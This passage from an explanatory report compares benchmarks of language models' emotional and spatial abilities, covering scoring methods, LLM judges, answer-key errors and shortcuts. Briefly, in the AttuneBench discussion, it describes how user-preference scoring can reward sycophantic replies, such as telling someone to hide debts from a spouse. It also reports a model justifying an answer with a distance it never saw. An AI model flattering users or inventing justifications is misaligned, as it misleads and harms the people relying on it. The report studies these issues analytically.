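The models differ most when choosing between two replies, where random guessing would score 0.5. Opus 4.7 did best, at 0.646, or about two right in three. Lubrano and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when a model puts the three replies in the participant's order, −1 when it reverses the order and about 0 when it ranks at random. Five models averaged below zero. Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) were close to random, while GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok 4, at about −0.13 each, tended slightly to reverse the participant's order.

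One possible reason is that the participants wrote one of the three replies themselves and presumably tended to like it. A model that favors polished machine prose would then reverse their ranking. All of the 11 models except Opus 4.6 also favored their own drafts over the participants' versions.

Every model did poorly at identifying the exact mood tags, with F1 scores between 0.106 and 0.141. Mistral Large found the most, but only about a quarter of the tags that participants had chosen. Partial credit raised the scores only to between 0.227 and 0.278, surprisingly low for such a lenient measure. Tagging was optional, so a model probably also lost points when it identified a mood shift where the participant had tagged none.

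Ten of the 11 models had their lowest composite score on romantic relationships. Partial-credit scores were lower when the participant's mood had worsened during the conversation (0.195) than when it had improved (0.287), so the models were worse at reading people when it probably mattered more. Their accuracy in judging what a reply had done fell slightly, from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last, though these conversations were short.

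### How well a person would do

Lubrano and colleagues ran a small pilot in which three people made the same predictions for seven of the conversations. The three scored 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722 at predicting which reply the participant liked better, while the 11 models averaged 0.542 on the same conversations. They scored between 0.168 and 0.192 at predicting exact mood tags, which was still poor but better than any model's score on the full set. They agreed with one another on only 58% of the reply comparisons.

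One of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched his own earlier choices on 60% of the pairs. If his preferences are equally strong on every pair, he picks the reply he prefers about 72% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.60). Even a system that always knew which reply he preferred would then match his original choices only about 72% of the time. This figure is very rough because it comes from one man and one conversation, but it suggests that the noise ceiling on this task is far below 1, and that Opus 4.7's 0.646 may be better than it looks.

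### Whether the skills come apart

Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in language models consists of separable skills. Their main evidence is how scores correlated across 2,200 results (11 models on 200 conversations each). Scores on similar tasks were correlated (.61 for the two mood-tag scores, for example), but scores on different kinds of task barely were. Scores for picking the preferred reply correlated −.04 with partial-credit mood-tag scores and −.10 with scores for knowing what the participant wanted the reply to do.

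Correlations near zero are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because noise in the scores also produces them. If 30% of the variation in each of two scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, two tests of the same skill would correlate at only .30. A score from a single six-exchange conversation depends a lot on luck.

The Opus models are better evidence. They were the best two at picking the preferred reply and the worst two at the yes/no questions about what the participant wanted, and luck in individual conversations would mostly average out over 200 of them. The pattern also held for individual participants, with an Opus model best at picking replies for 7 of the 11 and Mistral Large beating Opus 4.7 on the yes/no questions for nearly all of them. So at least these two tasks require different abilities, though it's less clear that both are emotional skills. Many of the yes/no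 questions probably have a usual answer (few people want a reply that sounds "overly formal or clinical"), so a model could score well by knowing what most people like. Choosing between three replies to the same message requires finer judgment.

Some of the apparent differences between models may not concern emotion. Participants who were dissatisfied with a conversation said what felt off, for instance that the model gave advice they didn't want. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored essentially zero at predicting these answers, but Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Ticking boxes at random would sometimes give the right answer, so a score near zero looks more like a problem with the answer format than a lack of insight.

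The separation also makes the composite hard to interpret, because its value depends on the weights Lubrano and colleagues chose. They gave the emotion part the least weight, partly because the models scored similarly on exact tags. Picking the preferred reply accounts for about 70% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. Going by the published averages, swapping the 49% and 27% weights would leave Opus 4.6 first but lift Qwen from seventh to third and drop Opus 4.7 from third to about sixth. Lubrano and colleagues advise readers of AttuneBench's public leaderboard to look at all the measures and not rely on the composite.

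### Who the participants were

The sample was small, with only eleven people, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. All eleven were native English speakers living in the United States. The chatbot in 119 of the conversations was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so most of the replies that participants judged came from a model much less capable than the models being tested.

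On the partial-credit score, models did much better on participants with no mental health diagnosis (0.310) than on those who reported one or more, including autism and ADHD (0.202). Lubrano and colleagues call this the clearest finding about participants, and it held for all 11 models. A real gap would matter a great deal, because people in distress are among those most likely to confide in a chatbot. But the comparison covers only six people without a diagnosis and five with one. If two of those five tagged their moods in an unusual way, every model would do worse on them, so the agreement among models is not further evidence that the gap is real.

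A larger panel might also have disagreed more. In Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard, which ranks models by the preferences of a broad set of people, age was the biggest source of disagreement among the demographic factors it covered. A panel of 11 is too small to show what any age group prefers.

### FACET: recognizing feelings and replying to them

FACET takes the opposite approach, with far more careful control over the questions and no participant at all. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, the work that introduced it, tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items, each in Chinese and English. Psychologists designed templates and rewrote model-written drafts, Claude Sonnet 4 generated more than 800 candidates from the results, and the psychologists filtered and revised them. (Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the nine models.)

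Three hundred of the items have fixed answers, split equally among five tasks: recognizing an openly expressed emotion, recognizing a hidden one, predicting how someone will feel, choosing the best response to a social dilemma, and rating the severity of a suicide risk from 1 to 5. For the three emotion tasks, the model chooses from 62 labels, and some items have more than one correct label. A random guess on a single-label item would be right less than 2% of the time.

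Hidden emotions were the hardest to recognize. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 38.33%, and GPT-5 got 31.94%. In one item, Mary finds out that her husband deleted his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was clearing his phone's memory. Mary replies that since he and his ex are chatting so happily, "do you want me to avoid it?" The answer key gives "Dissatisfaction / Anger". The list of labels also includes resentment, annoyance, irritability and grievance, and a model that picks one of these scores nothing, even though it has understood Mary. AttuneBench's partial credit would have given that answer most of the points.

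The English wording may also lower the scores. Scores on hidden emotions were much higher in Chinese, where GPT-5 reached 57.60%. The makers chose the 62 labels for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, and Mary's line reads like a translation. They checked the translations by translating them back, which catches changes in meaning better than it catches stilted English. So 38% probably underestimates how often these models notice hidden anger in ordinary English.

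Some of the other answers are debatable. In one dilemma, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party but doesn't know what the couple have agreed about fidelity. The day before the wedding, the bride asks him whether he noticed anything unusual. The answer scored as correct is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would instead choose the option of suggesting that she talk to the groom.

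In the suicide-risk task, the models' mistakes were mostly ratings that were too high. Several gave a raised risk rating to someone who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a vacation. Scores also varied more on this task than on any other fixed-answer task, from 33.89% for GLM-4.5 to 77.22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese.

In the remaining items, a model replies to a single message from an upset user. An LLM judge picks the better of two models' replies at a time, and each model's rating is based on these choices.

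| Model | Fixed answers, Chinese | Fixed answers, English | Reply rating, Chinese | Reply rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 (3rd) | 1,041 (7th) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 (9th) | 949 (8th) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1,054 (4th) | 1,164 (2nd) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 (1st) | 1,080 (5th) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 (2nd) | 1,263 (1st) |

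GPT-5 ranked second of the nine on fixed answers in both languages, but last or next to last on replies. Kimi K2 showed the reverse pattern. The two skills are not opposites, however, since Qwen3 235B came last on both in English. GPT-5's low average for replies in English hides a score of 1,474 for advice on coping with emotions, second only to Kimi K2. It earned 653 for matching the user's tone and 604 for sounding natural, so FACET's judge apparently found its replies useful but stiff.

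FACET suggests that models use stock phrases of sympathy because training on human ratings rewards them. That is plausible, but the study compared finished models without varying their training, so its data can't show whether training is the cause.

### What a rating gap means

The ratings in the table come from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. A player's rating changes after each game according to how surprising the result was:

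new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If K is 32 and two models both start at 1,000, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984. If a strong favorite wins, the ratings hardly change. The expected result depends only on the gap between the ratings:

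expected win rate of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In English, Kimi K2 leads GPT-5 by 314 points. Dividing 314 by 400 gives 0.785, and 10 to the power of 0.785 is about 6.1, so GPT-5 should win 1 ÷ 7.1 of the comparisons, or 14%. FACET also reports how often GPT-5 actually won, not counting draws, so readers can check this prediction.

| GPT-5's opponent | Rating gap | Expected win rate for GPT-5 | Actual win rate |
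|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, English | 314 | 14% | 1% |
| Kimi K2, Chinese | 389 | 10% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1, English | 215 | 23% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1, Chinese | 229 | 21% | 34% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, English | 130 | 32% | 9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, Chinese | 427 | 8% | 35% |

The formula predicts the winner correctly every time, but its predicted margin is far off about half the time. One reason is that FACET's ratings come from TrueSkill, a system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and big wins count for more than narrow ones. A model that wins narrowly most of the time can therefore end up with a lower rating than one that wins less often but by more. Another reason is that a single rating can't show which opponents a model does well against. In Chinese, GPT-5 won more than a third of its decided comparisons with Doubao, which ranked first, but only 12% of those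 with Kimi K2, which ranked second.

Elo ratings are also relative. GPT-5's rating of 949 ranks it only among the nine models in FACET, so a model with the same rating on another test could be much better or much worse.

### EQ-Bench 3 and its standings

EQ-Bench's third version, also by Samuel Paech, has the model role-play situations such as a quarrel between partners, a problem with a child or tension at work. Before each reply, the model writes what it and the other person are thinking and feeling. In other scenarios, it reads a transcript and analyzes how the people in it are interacting. An LLM judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, then either scores each transcript against a list of criteria or compares two models' transcripts from the same scenario. Comparison costs more but separates strong models better. It uses eight criteria, according to the EQ-Bench website, including empathy,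 depth of insight, and whether the model validated or challenged the person as the scene required.

LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes a test of 45 scenarios, most with three messages written in advance. The fixed messages give every model the same test, but they also prevent the other person from reacting to what the model says. If a model asks an angry husband exactly the right question, his next message will be the same as if it hadn't. A scenario like this can reward a perceptive reply, but it can't show whether the reply helped.

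The latest standings on LLM Stats put Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1,586 and Grok 4.1 second with 1,585. By the Elo formula, a one-point lead means winning 50.1% of comparisons, so the two are tied. They are also the only two models listed, and both come from xAI, so the table shows very little about which models are best at this. (Their predecessor, Grok 4, had the lowest composite on AttuneBench.)

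Of the three tests, AttuneBench covers the most recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both released by May 2026. FACET's results are older. GPT-5 has had several successors since, and OpenAI could easily have trained the stiffness out of them, so FACET's ranking is not a reliable guide to current models. The evidence that a model can be good at one skill and poor at another may last longer, because AttuneBench found something similar with newer models and a very different method.

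### Language models as judges

FACET and EQ-Bench 3 both rely on one language model to judge another's replies. FACET checked its judge more carefully than most benchmarks do. Three psychologists judged replies to 75 questions, and FACET measured how well seven candidate judges agreed with them, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a kappa of 0.641. GPT-5 had a slightly higher overall kappa, 0.665, but agreed with the psychologists much less than Gemini did on whether a reply sounded natural (0.429 compared with 0.570).

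GPT-5 lost most heavily on natural expression, which is also the quality the judge rated least reliably, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.570). The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the contestants. FACET hid the models' names, but a judge may still favor a style like its own. There is little sign of that here, as Gemini ranked itself third in Chinese and seventh in English.

Judges can also favor whichever reply they read first. RP-Bench, a hobbyist test of role-play, ran the same 168 comparisons twice with the order swapped, and 64% of the verdicts flipped. FACET guards against this by running every comparison in both orders. RP-Bench also collected 2,013 votes from people, and the rankings from its LLM judges correlated between −.31 and −.07 with the ranking from the votes. This is weak evidence about emotional skill, because voters in a role-play community may care more about an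 entertaining story than a perceptive one, but it shows that a panel of LLM judges can consistently disagree with the people who use the product.

For 25 of the conversations in AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues gave the models the participants' psychological profiles. With the profile, Opus 4.7 picked the preferred reply more accurately than any model in any other condition (0.695), but the grade that the judge, Mistral Large, gave Opus 4.7's own drafts fell from 0.833 to 0.506. They think the judge misgraded the drafts because the format of the model's answers had changed. The grade alone would have suggested that learning about the user made Opus 4.7 much worse.

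Agreement can be much higher than this. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, the automated judge matched the majority of expert raters in 83.3% of reviewed cases. But that judge looked for specific behaviors, which is easier than deciding which of two sympathetic replies is warmer. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* concludes that automated graders cannot yet replace human listeners when a judgment depends on how something sounds or on reading a social situation.

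### A taste for one kind of reply

A judge that agreed perfectly with the psychologists would still share their preferences. FACET tells its judge to prefer questions about feelings to questions about facts. If a user feels bad and can't explain why, the judge is to rate asking whether the feeling is like "an inner emptiness, or a suffocating pressure" above asking for the reasons. FACET also tells the judge to mark down replies that are long, use lists or rely on stock phrases. In English, a reply of more than 300 words has to be clearly better than the other reply to be rated its equal.

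GPT-5 tends to break these rules. In one FACET scenario, a woman cooked a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband, who had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife, came home late without a gift. Doubao asked whether it was "like something was stuck in your chest" when she forced a smile. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then suggested ways to talk to her husband and gave her a list of options. Doubao's reply is closer to what a good counselor would say in the first few minutes. But some people would find the question about her chest presumptuous, and a woman who had already cried about it with her sister might want to know what to say to her husband the next morning.

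We can't tell from FACET which of these women is asking, because nobody sent the message. AttuneBench includes this information, since one of its questions is whether the participant wanted to vent, sort out their feelings or think through a decision. AttuneBench, which has 11 participants, is therefore probably the better model for future tests, and FACET the better source of difficult questions. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) instead draws on more than 80 licensed mental health experts to set the standard for realistic conversations. With that many experts, no one person's taste should have much influence, though experts as a group may still like things that users don't.

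Letting users decide which reply is better can reward sycophancy. Ana knows which reply she liked, but if she has been hiding her debts from her husband, she may well like the one that tells her he doesn't need to know. A model that had learned to predict such preferences, including the ones for sycophantic replies, would get full marks on AttuneBench.

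## How models do on spatial tests

Researchers test spatial ability mainly by giving models puzzles about shapes and layouts, asking them about videos of real rooms, or having them control a robot. Nearly every question has a measurable right answer, but some of the best-known scores are still not easy to interpret, and older scores come from models that did much worse than today's.

### Shapes and layouts

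*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) answers its title question with "Not yet." The researchers built a test called SPACE at Apple, with 15 tasks drawn from research on human and animal minds. They presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

In one task, the model sees a picture of randomly scattered objects. It has to imagine standing at one object, such as a bat, and facing another, such as a book, then choose the direction of a third, such as an apple, from four options. If the book is directly below the bat in the picture and the apple is to the bat's right, someone standing at the bat and facing the book is looking down the page, so the apple is on their left. A model that uses the direction as it appears in the picture would wrongly place the apple on the right.

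People chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guessing would get 25%. Most of the tasks also had a text version that used arrays of characters instead of pictures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on those.

| Task | People, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another viewpoint | 80% | 22% | 50% |
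| Recognizing a rotated shape | 79% | 30% | 38% |
| Repeating the order in which blocks were tapped | 100% | 57% | 98% |
| Adding two grids of dots | 98% | 48% | 92% |

The written version of the rotation task is easier because it uses flat shapes, but the other three written tasks closely match their picture versions. A good part of the models' difficulty in 2024 was therefore in perceiving the pictures, and they could often do the reasoning when given the picture as text.

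Five of the tasks concern whole environments. The model watches a walkthrough of a virtual space and then judges directions and distances between landmarks, picks the right map, retraces the route, or finds a shortcut that the walkthrough missed. The psychologist Edward Tolman studied shortcuts in rats in the 1940s, because an animal that takes one presumably has some kind of map in its head. SPACE scores a route by its length:

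route score = shortest possible route ÷ route taken (or 0 if the model never arrives)

A model that walks 40 meters to reach a goal 20 meters away scores 50%. From a first-person view, GPT-4o averaged 7% on retracing routes and 6% on finding shortcuts. With an overhead map of its surroundings, it scored 24% and 26% on the same tasks.

The models performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that they fell short of animals' spatial intelligence. But the team tested no animals, and the human scores cover only the multiple-choice tasks. A rat in a maze can also use its body, whiskers and sense of smell, while the models were given a series of still images. The evidence that the models do worse than people is much stronger than the evidence that they do worse than rats.

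The models tested on SPACE were replaced long ago, so it is now mostly useful as history. Similar tests of newer models give mixed results. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports that a model with special training in spatial tasks scored 76.2% on the small version of MindCube, a test about scenes photographed from a few viewpoints. That was the highest score of any model in the comparison, but people scored 94.5%.

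The gap is wider on SSoN ("Same Space or Not"), which Princeton's AI lab released in late 2026. A model sees four photographs of indoor scenes and must pick the one from a different place. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026) reports that people scored 83.3% and the best model 39.7%, while most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Models did noticeably better when given the camera's true position and settings, but still scored below 50%. Training on the task nearly doubled accuracy on rooms the models had never seen, which suggests that the ability can be learned and that the models had just had too little practice.

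But on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human baseline, with both scoring 0.586. In this test, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in a row, keeping notes as it goes. The score measures how well the plan shows which rooms connect, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one.

These two results are compatible because people are good at noticing that a photograph shows the wrong room but not especially good at drawing floor plans. An agent that can work slowly through 20 photographs has a better chance of matching people at the floor plans. Human level is a lower bar on Blueprint-Bench 2 than on SSoN, so whether AI has matched people at spatial reasoning depends on which benchmark is used.

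Models have improved quickly where researchers have tracked the same task over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests whether models can spot assembly mistakes in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best model scored 28% in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

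### Distances and layouts from video

VSI-Bench is the test closest to Li's example of counting chairs, and she helped make it. For *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, labs and factories. In a typical item, the model watches a video of an apartment and estimates the distance from the keyboard to the TV in meters. Other questions are about the number of cabinets, the size of a room, the order in which objects appear, or the turns on a route.

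Numerical answers get partial credit based on ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points. The score is the share of those tolerances that the answer falls within. If the keyboard is 2.5 meters from the TV, an answer of 2.6 meters is off by 4%, which is within all ten tolerances, so it scores 100%. An answer of 3.2 meters is off by 28%, which is within only the five loosest, so it scores 50%.

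People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points ahead of the best model of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order but did much worse at estimating measurements in meters, where Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to them. The 79% average is therefore an odd target, because a model could reach it by estimating sizes well while still doing poorly on layout.

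Yang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro explain 163 of its wrong answers, and used the explanations to attribute about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and the rest to poor vision or language. A model's explanation of its own mistake may not be the real cause, however. Telling the model to think step by step lowered its average by about 4%. Having it first sketch the room on a 10-by-10 grid raised its accuracy on which object was nearer from 46% to 56%. With a correct map in place of its own sketch, it reached 66%, so a bad map was only part of the problem.

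Later general-purpose models improved slowly. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports 49.1 for GPT-5 and 52.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. The high scores of 2026 come from much smaller models trained specifically on spatial questions. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0, *SpatialMind* (2026) 72.3, and *SpatialDuet* (2026) 64.1 from a pair of very small models that divide the questions between them.

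The gap with people in average scores has shrunk from 33 points to 6, but the averages hide weak results on some tasks. Cambrian-S, another specially trained model, scored 67.5 overall but only 41.8 on planning a route, where people scored at least 94.

### Answering without looking

Some of those gains have little to do with seeing. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues, several of whom helped create VSI-Bench, trained a small video model on 10,000 questions written from the benchmark's own templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the videos, the model scored 25.9 before training and 44.7 after, which is about what Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with the videos. The gain was almost as large without the videos (18.8 points) as with them (20.4 points).

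Part of the reason is ordinary knowledge, since a model that has read about refrigerators can guess how tall one is. The answers also follow patterns. CV-Bench, a similar test that uses still images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. When one of the objects is a book, the book is closer in 60 of 64 questions, and when one is a bookcase, the bookcase is never closer.

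The counting questions are the worst case. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReVSI*, found that a model would score 62% on them by answering "2" every time. The answer is 2 in 53% of cases, and partial credit probably accounts for the rest, since a guess of 2 when the answer is 3 still earns 40%. GPT-5 scored 52.4 on these questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.2, both lower than a model that always answered "2" would score.

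It would be easy to conclude that the leading models of 2025 could not count furniture, as Li said that November. Zhang and colleagues' work makes that less certain. Many of VSI-Bench's answers came from three-dimensional scans that missed objects plainly visible in the videos, got sizes wrong or gave doors impossible heights. Models also often receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video, so the chair in question may never have been in front of them. When Zhang and colleagues re-annotated 381 scenes by hand and matched each question to the frames the model actually received, every commercial model they tested did as well as before or better. Open models dropped by up to 40%, and the specially trained ones kept only part of their advantage. (People's scores of 94% or more are hard to square with an answer key this bad, but they come from only 50 questions per task.)

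The researchers also cut every frame that showed a particular object, so that the right count was zero. Specially trained models often still reported the object. When the researchers replaced the video with black frames and asked for an object's size, several models still did surprisingly well. A household robot will need to know how big things usually are, but on a visual test, that knowledge lets a model pass without using the video.

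There are two remedies, and both have drawbacks. Brown and colleagues removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, mostly those that were easy to guess. Their trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The remaining test is fairer, but it is much smaller and has a different mix of questions. The other remedy is to write questions that are hard to guess and publish a model's score without the visual input next to its normal score. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. In one question it got right without the images, it had to say whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. It answered "no" and justified this with a distance it had never seen.

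### Acting in a space

Guessing helps less when a model controls a robot, because the robot has to actually put the plate in the rack. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice runs at a task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

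Making pour-over coffee is one of the ten tasks. The robot has to pour water from a kettle through a dripper into a vessel, and it succeeds if at least 150 milliliters go through and it spills no more than 5%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of the 70 episodes of the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package on the way. But across 90 attempts by all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine. The humanoids that El Kaliouby said could unload a dishwasher and fold laundry presumably run on software trained for those jobs.

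Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF has models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of its attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every dedicated robot controller, though most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

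These scores depend on more than spatial understanding. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat the specialist controllers on spatial understanding, but all four lost to one specialist on handling objects, such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognized a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It succeeded after a hint to grab the handles. Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. A failure with the laundry may therefore reflect trouble controlling the robot more than poor spatial understanding.

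### Why spatial mistakes are easier to catch

Spatial tests, like emotional ones, have had wrong answer keys, badly worded questions and shortcuts. The difference is that Zhang and colleagues could repair VSI-Bench by measuring again from the videos and scans, which showed that the old answers were wrong. Some errors were obvious without checking the room, such as doors with impossible heights. A label for a feeling can't be ruled out that way, because people sometimes react unexpectedly, for example by laughing at a funeral.

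They also dropped questions that had no clear answer, such as the number of shoes in a room or the area of an open-plan library. Makers of emotional tests drop ambiguous items too, but they lose more by doing so. The shoe question doesn't specify whether a pair counts as one or two, which better wording would fix. When a student might be ashamed or angry, the ambiguity comes from the student rather than the wording, and working with it is much of the skill.

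Some spatial errors stay hidden. In SSoN, nearly 30% of the correct answers had unsound explanations. But a robot that is wrong about the layout of a kitchen will eventually hit a table, while a student whose teacher misreads them may just say thanks and leave without the teacher noticing the mistake.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two abilities by test score, the same models have to take both kinds of test. The human baselines should come from similar people who answer the same items under the same conditions and didn't help write the answer key. Each test also needs a known ceiling. On a spatial test, the ceiling should be close to 100% once the key is right, and a model can beat people at making estimates in meters. On an emotional test, disagreement among people lowers the ceiling, sometimes by a lot. SPACE suggests that both tests should also use the same medium, because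 models do better with text than with pictures.

No published study meets all four conditions. The closest match is a pair of scores for one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It averaged 76% on Schlegel and colleagues' five emotional tests, 20 points above people, and 42.1 on VSI-Bench, 37 points below them. The two scores are not directly comparable, since the emotional tests were in writing and the spatial one was on video.

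The use of pictures explains only part of the gap between models and people. On the seven multiple-choice SPACE tasks about shapes and small layouts that come in both picture and text form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed people by an average of 42 points with pictures and 23 points with text. So models of that generation did worse than people on written spatial puzzles, even though they did better on written emotional ones. That lead probably doesn't extend to speech, since newer models still had trouble recognizing emotion in a voice.

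For a rough comparison across tests with different scales, one can ask how much of people's lead over guessing a model has made up:

share of the human lead = (model − guessing) ÷ (people − guessing)

On SSoN, this score is (39.7 − 25) ÷ (83.3 − 25), or 25%. A model that guesses scores 0%, one that matches people scores 100%, and one that beats them scores above 100%.

| Test | Model score | People | Guessing | Share of the human lead |
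|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, directions from a first-person view | GPT-4o, 32.0 | 82.8 | 25 | 12% |
| VSI-Bench, general-purpose model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.7 | 79 | 34 | 42% |
| VSI-Bench, specially trained model | SpatialSpeak, 73.0 | 79 | 34 | 87% |
| SSoN | Best model, 39.7 | 83.3 | 25 | 25% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 0.586 | 0.586 | 0 | 100% |
| STEU, naming a character's emotion | Average of six models, 78 | 60 | 20 | 145% |
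| CHIARO, emotions of two people | GPT-5.5, 67.3 | About 93 | About 20 | 65% |
| AttuneBench, which reply the user preferred | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.6 | 50 to 72 | 50 | Too few people to say |

(For VSI-Bench, "guessing" means always giving the most common answer to each type of question. FACET is missing because it has no human score to set against the models'.)

The table doesn't support a firm ranking of spatial and emotional tests by difficulty. The spatial rows range from 12% to 100% and the emotional rows from 65% to 145%, and the years, models and people differ from row to row. It tentatively suggests that spatial tests have been harder for models than written emotional tests, most clearly in 2024, and that the difference has since shrunk.

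That bears only on how far AI falls short of people, which is one of the four senses of "hard". Scores give at most a hint about whether the evidence settles the answer. People get 94% or more on questions about the layout of a room, whereas the three raters in AttuneBench's pilot agreed on only 58% of the reply comparisons. The best clue about scarcity of data is that training nearly doubled scores on SSoN in unfamiliar rooms. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for emotion, with answers scored against what real people felt. Scores don't show how hard answers are to check, because somebody had to settle on the right answers before anything could be scored.

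## What emotionally skilled AI does to the people who use it

Testing whether a reply helps someone, rather than whether a judge likes it, takes experiments on the people who receive the replies. In these experiments, people value what language models write to them about their troubles, though most would still rather hear from a person. Other experiments show how careless training, or a company that profits from long conversations, can make the same appeal harmful to users.

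### Rating the machine higher, choosing the person

The most direct evidence on what people prefer comes from four experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *Communications Psychology*), which let people choose between human and AI sympathy. In the first experiment, 152 adults saw two decks of cards on a screen, labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". In each of 20 rounds, they imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck, read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale for things like how compassionate it was and whether it made them feel cared for. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human ones.

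The second experiment repeated this with students. The third used better human replies, some written by trained crisis responders, and mixed happy situations with sad ones. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI for each. The researchers then obtained new replies to one situation of each kind, and the participants came back to rate them.

| Experiment | Participants | Authors of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in the ratings |
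|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| 2 | 196 students | Five research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults, own situations | Online strangers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In every experiment, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". Neither the preference for humans nor the AI's lead in ratings was very strong. People chose the human 57% of the time, or about 11 rounds out of 20, and a quarter of the participants in the first experiment picked the AI in most rounds. The AI's replies were rated nearly a point higher than those of five human assistants who had each written 40 replies to imaginary people, but only about a fifth of a point higher when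 the human writers were better.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found a similar lead when 556 outsiders compared replies to other people's experiences. The raters preferred the AI's replies to those of both selected ordinary people and crisis responders, and telling them who had written each reply did not reverse this preference.

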